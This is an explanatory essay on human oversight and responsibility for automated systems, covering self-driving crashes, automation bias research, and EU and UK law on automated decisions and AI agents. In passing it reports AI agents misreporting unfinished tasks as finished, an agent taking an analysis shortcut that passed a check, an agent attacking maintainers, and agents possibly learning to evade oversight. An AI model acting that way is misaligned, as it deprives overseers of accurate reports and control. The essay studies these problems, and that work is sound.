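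The method for deciding close cases matters because software applies it at scale. A doctor who follows a hunch in a close case affects one patient, but software that always favours the younger patient in close cases affects every older patient in the same position. The hospital can answer for such a rule if it chose the rule openly, but not if the rule emerged from training without anyone knowing. None of this excuses Ana's lorry, because the reasons for stopping were overwhelming.

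### Measuring the two conditions

Tracking concerns what a system *would* do in situations that may never arise, and no test can cover all of them. But testers can change one reason at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a framework for doing this with driving decisions made by vision-language models, which process images and text. It checks whether the decisions respond systematically to human reasons that the testers state.

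Anthropic's re-runs of its security incidents were in effect a test of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.7 tracked the operator's prohibition in these re-runs but not the most important reason for giving one, that the target was a real business. A test that varied only the instructions would have missed this failure.

Tracing is harder to measure because it concerns what people understand. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how measurements of drivers' behaviour relate to their own reports of control in two arrangements, one in which the driver and the automation both act on the steering wheel and one in which they take turns. Both kinds of evidence are necessary. Until the warning sounded, Ana might have reported feeling completely in control, but only because she didn't know how little time she would have to respond.

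### Control before the system acts

Human control is also difficult when software works through many small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would save no time, and if she looked only at overall results, she would often notice a problem too late. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of the requests came from her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved that pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

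They propose that she exercise much of her control in advance, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes a "normative agenda" that states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should consider when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she examines its work for patterns, discovers commitments she had never thought to write down, and revises the agenda. In the terms used for vehicles, she is making her distal reasons explicit so that the agent can track them.

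A written agenda is not enough on its own, so Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. It must be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, rather than only a fixed list of rules. It must keep records that the person who writes the agenda can realistically read. It must also let her revisions reliably change what the agent does, soon enough to matter. She is at fault if she writes a careless agenda or skips the inspections, while the provider is accountable if the agent ignores a good agenda. Under Kiener's principle of strict answerability, she owes those affected an explanation even if everyone did their part and harm still occurred.

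MJ Rathbun's operator gave the AI agent something like an agenda, in the form of a task and a personality file, but also told it to answer maintainers by itself, which is the opposite of telling it to hand decisions back. The operator reviewed the attack only to the extent of making one remark about acting more professionally.

A company could produce agendas and inspection reports that make it look in control without changing anything. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their requirements make such a pretence easier to spot but don't prevent it. They also think current AI agents probably don't meet the requirements. Shapira and colleagues, whom they cite, found agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An inspection that relied on the agents' own reports would not catch this. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk uses need anticipatory oversight and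 the technology can't yet support it, people should postpone those uses.

### Whether prior control can replace the power to intervene

Wood (2025) argues that prior control can sometimes replace human intervention. He defends weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved at the time, arguing that limits set beforehand can preserve clear lines of control and responsibility. Baum and colleagues more cautiously regard prior control as a complement to intervention, since an agenda is partly meant to specify when a human must step in.

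Ana's crash partly supports Wood, because only decisions made before the warning could have prevented the death. The manufacturer could have made the warning come a second sooner, or the company could have limited the lorry to 43 kilometres an hour, which would have given Ana enough time to stop after a two-second warning. That limit would be too low for a motorway service but might be reasonable in a depot. Limits set in advance work best where people can foresee the dangerous situations and keep the system out of them.

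Rules that tell a machine to ask for help when it is in trouble work less well when it misjudges its situation, because they depend on the machine detecting the trouble. The lorry's warning, which was an instruction to hand control back to a human, came late because the software had misread the road. An AI agent that doesn't detect that it is turning students away won't report it. The most dangerous errors are often those the system doesn't detect, so somebody needs to be able to notice them independently and stop the system. That could be the person in the cab or a safety manager who watches for near misses across the fleet, although the manager would usually act too late to prevent the first crash.

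Wood's argument is strongest on responsibility. If a commander or a company sets the limits fully understanding what the system can do, we know who must answer for the result, even if nobody could have intervened. But people want meaningful control to prevent harm as well as to make blame fair, and limits set in advance can make blame fair without preventing harm. The family of the man in the stationary car would know whom to question, but a working means of stopping the lorry might have saved him.

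## What supervisors can do and how much they are blamed

A brake pedal or stop button helps only if the supervisor notices the problem and acts in time. Psychologists were measuring how well people do this decades before anyone supervised an AI system, and their results affect how much we can fairly expect of Ana.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are also bad at both of these jobs, and even a highly motivated person's attention drops after about half an hour of watching for a rare event. Operators who seldom do the task by hand lose the skill, yet they need more skill than usual when the machine fails, because something unusual is probably happening.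 Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators, since those operators get the least practice. She also noted that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the person can't check its reasoning and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to intervene when a car is driving itself. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages under different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, they had already practised a takeover, or the warning was a sound or a vibration.

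We have assumed so far that Ana needs one second to reach the brake. If she needed 2.7 seconds, her lorry would hit the stationary car at its full 80 kilometres an hour. With a three-second warning, she would have about 6 metres to brake and would still hit the car at roughly 74. To stop in time she would need about 4.6 seconds' warning. One second is realistic for a driver who is already watching the road and sees the danger, but a manufacturer who relied on it would be designing for drivers at their best. Many of the studies also took place in simulators, where people expect something to happen soon.

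Supervisors also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

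Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. This casts doubt on rules, such as the EU's, that call for overseers to remain aware of it.

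Ben Green examined 41 similar policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't do what most of the policies require. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame its front-line staff for the results. He would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

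Green's criticism is strongest where the supervisor has no good way to tell that the algorithm is wrong. Ana can see a stationary car through the windscreen even if the software has missed it, so her supervision could help. The haulage company would still have to show that drivers in her position do notice such cars after hours in which the lorry has made no mistakes.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent's supervisor often cannot directly see what the agent is doing. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on its own routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. That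 fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Reviewing an AI system's steps can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating AI agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Watching the work as it happens is even harder, because the supervisor has to understand the same material while it keeps changing. She could prevent more mistakes by giving detailed instructions at the start, but if she specifies every step, she has done much of the work herself.

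Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. Builders tend to provide the means of intervening, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, but neglect the knowledge and visibility a supervisor needs to judge when to use them. Like Bainbridge, they think a highly reliable system can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Their evidence shows how errors escape notice but not how often. The laboratory's members were looking for errors, so ordinary users would probably find fewer.

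Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how ordinary users work with its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising better by watching for trouble instead of approving every step, but this is uncertain because the figures don't include how many mistakes each group missed.

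### How supervising changes people

Automation also affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are the ones acting. Psychologists can measure this feeling indirectly. When people deliberately cause an effect, such as by pressing a key that sounds a tone, the interval between the action and the effect seems shorter to them than it is. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), in which participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic. As the researchers automated more of the task, participants gave longer estimates and reported feeling less in control.

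These feelings may have been accurate, since the participants were doing less. They are not evidence that a supervisor is less responsible. But a person who doesn't feel that an outcome is her doing may take less care over it, so a company that automates her work may make it harder for her to stay as engaged as it expects.

Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a program that reported for them, about 75% were honest. When they only set the program's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or writing it into a rule. In related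 experiments with written instructions, language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out a fully dishonest request.

The stakes in the experiments were small, so the percentages may not carry over to a business. But the results weaken a common excuse. A manager who tells an AI agent to get a delivery there by noon, whatever it takes, can say she never asked it to break the law. Her vagueness may be an oversight, or it may be deliberate, so that she benefits from the lawbreaking without having asked for it.

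### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation and designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Elish thinks people misplace blame in this way because control is now spread among many people and machines, while our ideas about responsibility still focus on individuals.

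The term "moral crumple zone" applies only if the operator had little control. A negligent operator who gets the blame she deserves isn't one, although she may become one if she also gets blame that other people deserve. Elish's historical cases show that operators can be blamed for other people's failures, but they can't show whether people generally judge this way.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a person or a machine. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. But if a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be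 too lenient about faulty software, and suggested that national legislation should set the safety standards instead.

People in these experiments did not automatically blame the human. If Ana was watching and a van hid the stationary car, they would probably blame the software. They would probably blame it less if she was on her phone, even though it made the same mistake.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds in the NTSB's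 *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 70 km/h | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of its path | Looking down |
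| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still out of its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its path, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
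| 0.02 | Travelling at 63 km/h | Began to steer |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

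The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The alert came less than four metres before the impact, too late to help her. But unlike Ana, she could have seen the danger for herself. In a test at the site, a police officer who was driving could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. With the average response time of 2.7 seconds, the operator could have stopped in about 75 metres, and Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the car first detected her.

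The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's unsafe crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Yet it described the operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

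Uber had also removed a safeguard less than five months before the crash, when it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that competitors such as Cruise used two. Uber said that a new tablet let one person do both jobs, and the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. It went back to two people per car after the crash.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so that fell to the courts. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges for Herzberg's death.

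### Dividing fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault into percentages. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). McGee, who had already settled with the victims, bore the remaining 67%, according to the lawsuit tracker *Tesla on Trial*. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

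Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. This defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts. The Benavides case was different because the victims were bystanders. Their lawyers argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The first two measures would protect other people from a driver who neglects to supervise. The lawyers could therefore admit that McGee was careless and still blame Tesla for failing to plan for it.

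The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance, and the brief argues that making manufacturers pay for such recklessness will discourage them from adding safety features. The point about the accelerator is serious, because it makes McGee much more like an ordinary bad driver than the Tempe operator was. But a manufacturer that sells a system that steers for people can expect some of them to stop watching the road, and can be at fault for making that too easy.

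The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The verdict gives some support to Awad and colleagues' prediction, because the jury assigned the driver, McGee, twice as much fault as Tesla. But McGee's mistakes were so serious that the jury may have been right about him, and the punitive damages suggest that it was not especially lenient towards Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was primarily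 responsible. This fails as a moral argument, because someone with the smaller share of fault for a crash can still have behaved recklessly. One of the questions on appeal is whether Tesla did so under Florida law.

### Whether accepting the job makes the blame fair

People who find the idea of a moral crumple zone too forgiving can point out that the Tempe operator's job was to watch the road. She accepted the job, had three weeks' training and worked under rules that made using a phone grounds for dismissal. Research on attention explains why a supervisor's mind wanders after half an hour, but it doesn't excuse putting on a television show. She deserved blame because she could have avoided this lapse, and Herzberg's death was the kind of harm she was there to prevent.

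Uber deserved no less blame because the operator was also at fault. As Kiener argues about answerability, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because somebody else contributed. Uber knew that operators used their phones, rarely checked on them and had recently removed the second person who might have noticed. It could predict that sooner or later an operator would be looking down when the software failed, even if it couldn't predict which one. Blaming the operator was fair, but treating her conviction as the full account of who was at fault made her a moral crumple zone for the others responsible.

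Accepting a job also can't make someone responsible for failing to do the impossible, such as stopping Ana's lorry within two seconds. Supervisors can only partly control whether their minds wander. An employer can ask a supervisor to put her phone away and take her breaks, and can blame her if she refuses. If it asks for eight hours of unbroken attention to a machine that almost never fails, nearly everyone will fall short at some point, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. Some legislatures avoid the problem by giving a vehicle's occupant immunity for how the vehicle drives while an automated driving system is engaged.

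### Workers who answer for a system's decisions

Supervisors sometimes also have to answer for a machine when there has been no crash. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other automated decision systems, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management roles or under automated scheduling. The six doctors used their systems as assistants and made the final decisions themselves. The bankers had much less power because software approved or rejected each loan, but they still had to tell the customer. One banker said, "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it."

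Bankers often couldn't explain the software's loan decisions. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could do was apologize. Two branch managers had seen customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but the software gave the managers little opportunity to record this or change the result. This is a capability gap, because the bankers had to justify decisions without the information to explain them or the authority to correct them. Lee and colleagues call the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry".

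In the management group, workers often had the authority to disagree with the system, but using it made things harder for them. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the system's recommendation and that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A recruiter might be sure that the system is wrong and still decide that the argument isn't worth having. This differs from automation bias, in which people trust the system too much, as the students in the flight simulator seem to have done. If an audit found few overrides, the staff might have agreed with the system, stopped checking it or been avoiding trouble, and the audit couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

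Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The interviewees for each arrangement also came mostly from one line of work, so some of what the bankers said may reflect banking rather than the arrangement. Still, SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports similar findings from a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employers expected workers to defend AI-generated decisions.

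Lee and colleagues suggest giving such workers reasons they can pass on to customers, including what would have to change to get a different answer, and a way to correct decisions that overlook something important. SmarterArticles also describes a September 2026 article, based on a survey of experts by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, that advises companies to name an accountable human for every decision. That would cost a company less, but a bank could do it by naming the loan officer and still give him no reasons to pass on to the customer, so he could only apologize.

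## When a decision made with a machine counts as human

Lee and colleagues interviewed loan officers who had to deliver decisions that software had made. Customers heard "no" from a person, and the letter may well have had a person's name on it. Whether such a decision counts as human or automated matters because many laws treat automated decisions more strictly. A company usually gains if the decision counts as human, because fewer rules then apply, and the easiest way to achieve that is to have someone sign it.

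### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

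A rule that covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems easy to avoid by leaving the final decision to a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After it gave one lender negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

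The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 applies to a decision that is solely automated and has a significant effect. Nobody disputed that software produced the score, and the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. On the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

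The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave people like OQ without protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because a national law can authorise it, but the German court seriously doubted whether the existing German law did so validly.

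Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, doubts that a score is as clearly a decision as the court suggests. On the court's reading, SCHUFA makes a decision when one bank follows its score but perhaps not when another gives the score little weight, although SCHUFA does the same thing both times. This is less strange than it sounds, since Davidson's man also alerted a burglar only because one happened to be outside. A more practical difficulty is that a refusal rate doesn't show whether a clerk follows every score without thinking or studies each file and agrees with the score, because either clerk would turn down almost everybody with a low score.

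Other cases are simpler because no human reviewed the decision before it took effect. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). A review after the suspension would have come too late to prevent a driver from losing income. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed the fine.

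### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on this came fully into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could exclude token reviews or allow them.

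The Act also changes the rules for automated decisions. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions, with some exceptions. UK law now generally allows them, provided organisations tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps stricter limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. A sham human review can therefore disguise a decision that EU law forbids, while in the UK it usually deprives someone of the right to have a person look at their case properly.

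The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the new test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of its guidance on automated decision-making. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. The reviewer must do this for every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a human resources manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness, which counts as a human decision. The final version may differ, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming in November.

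The draft also rules out counting the people who designed the system, because they did their work long before the individual cases arose. This can be consistent with the argument that people can exercise control in advance. The research head in Baum and colleagues' example controls her AI agent partly by writing its agenda, but if the agent made a significant decision about a student, the ICO would still call the decision automated. Her control in advance may be enough to make her responsible for the decision, but the student also has an interest in somebody considering his particular case, which she can't do by writing an agenda beforehand.

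The ICO's criteria can distinguish a thoughtless reviewer from a careful one, which a refusal rate can't. But applying them requires evidence about how reviewers work, and refusals are much easier to count. A regulator could sensibly use the count to decide where to look, then check how long reviewers spend on a file, what they see and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could reject a result but never reads it would meet this test. An officer who can only accept or stop would also meet it. Chiodo and colleagues call this second arrangement trivial monitoring.

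### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk and requires a human overseer for them, whether or not she takes the individual decisions. Article 14 mainly covers what the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must make possible. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. In any particular case, she must be able to decide against using the system, or to ignore, override or reverse its output. She also needs a stop button or something similar that halts the system safely. The developer can build these measures in or tell the deployer which ones to put in place.

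Article 26 gives the deployer its own duties. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

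Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks job applicants. If the software shows her a score but nothing to help her interpret it, the developer has probably failed. If it shows her everything she needs but her employer allows her only twenty seconds per applicant, the deployer has failed. The two articles thus make someone responsible for closing each part of a capability gap. They don't require anyone to show that the overseer catches mistakes in practice, evidence that Green thinks agencies should have to produce first.

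An amendment postponed all of these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", a person who is held liable for a system's failures, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Article 14 could make this easier, because after an accident a company could point out that the overseer had training, knew about automation bias and had a stop button, and ask why she didn't press it. The Act itself helps the company less than this suggests, because its duties and fines fall on developers and deployers, not on the employee at the screen. If she had no real authority or was overloaded, Article 26 also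 supports her reply that the deployer broke its duty before she made any mistake. She is more at risk from employers' disciplinary procedures and other areas of law, where she may have to prove all this herself.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

The AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes little difference to whether the Act applies, because an AI agent easily meets its definition of an AI system. Which rules apply depends on where the agent works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. An agent that answers customers' questions mainly has to make clear that it is an AI. If the same kind of software screens CVs and drafts the rejection emails, it is high-risk, and Article 22 of the GDPR may apply as well.

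Complying with one of these rules doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. If a recruitment agent rejects 500 people overnight while a well-trained overseer watches a dashboard and can stop it at any time, the arrangement might satisfy Article 14. But if nobody considers the applications, each rejection could still be a solely automated decision under Article 22. To rely on the overseer for both rules, the company would have to slow the agent enough for her to read each application.

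Nannini and colleagues identify a harder problem with agents that change while in use, for instance by accumulating memories or adapting to feedback. Developers must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Unless someone can trace how an agent's behaviour has drifted, nobody can tell whether it is still the system the developer assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents of this kind can't currently comply with the Act. They also warn that training by trial and error may teach agents to evade oversight, which would defeat the purpose of a stop button. They advise developers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data and systems it accesses, and the people it affects.

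In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can use, and to set checkpoints where a human must approve the next step. It also recommends technical controls, testing, and giving users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

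Checkpoints require human approval only for the most important steps, such as a large payment or deleting a database. This uses the human's time better than requiring approval for everything, but it works only if the dangerous steps look important beforehand. The agent that turned away a professor's students did so through many small refusals, none of which would have triggered a checkpoint. Approval also means little if the human sees only the agent's own summary of its work, since agents sometimes report finishing work they haven't finished.

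### What the human is there to do

These laws require different things of the human. The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, distinguishes requirements for a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" and a "supply chain input". Article 22 pushes companies towards using a final decision-maker, because its prohibition doesn't apply when a human really decides. Article 14 is closer to requiring a system operator, who runs or watches the system without having to decide each case. The term "supply chain input" suggests human labour that a business buys in as a component of a service, such as a contractor's staff who review whatever the software sends them. These reviewers may never meet anyone at the company that chose the software, which makes it hard for them to get it changed.

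Goldenfein argues that companies use these arrangements to manage efficiency, compliance and liability together. This would help explain why legislators and companies keep turning to human oversight even though, in his reading, studies consistently find that it doesn't improve a system's performance. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence on performance is more mixed than he suggests. An overseer who can see what the machine has missed, as the Tempe operator could have, is in a much better position than one who has only the machine's output.

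Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, divide the human's possible roles more finely:

| Role | What the human is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adjust for unusual situations or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate |
| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of having only a machine judge them |
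| Accountability | Be someone to hold liable or to blame |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has dealt with the matter, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

One person can have several of these roles, but the roles require different powers. The loan officers mostly had an interface role, because they explained the system to customers. Some customers probably assumed that the officers also had a corrective role. A person in a friction role should take her time, so she is a bad choice for a resilience role that requires a response within seconds. If a law only requires a human to be involved, an employer can choose the cheapest role and claim to have complied.

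Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worried about an algorithm's weaknesses add a human, expecting to combine the strengths of both, but overlook the new problems this creates. Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators state the human's role and then regulate the human and the machine as one system, as railway and nuclear regulators do. They cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to do this. The final Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but its stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights is so broad that several of the nine roles could serve it.

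### Who prescribes in Utah?

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The software chooses from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, she reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that she checks a sample each week. The ICO's criteria are a useful test of whose decision each prescription is, although European and British data law doesn't govern the pilot.

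For the first 100 patients, the physician can be the prescriber in the full sense if she studies the patient's information and can choose a different treatment. She acts before the patient gets the medicine, and she has the training to understand what could go wrong. If she can only approve or refuse the draft, the machine chose the medicine and she only declined to veto it. A veto can still protect a patient, and she must answer for how she uses it. The price is a reason for some doubt about how closely she studies the information, because $4.99 doesn't buy much of a physician's time.

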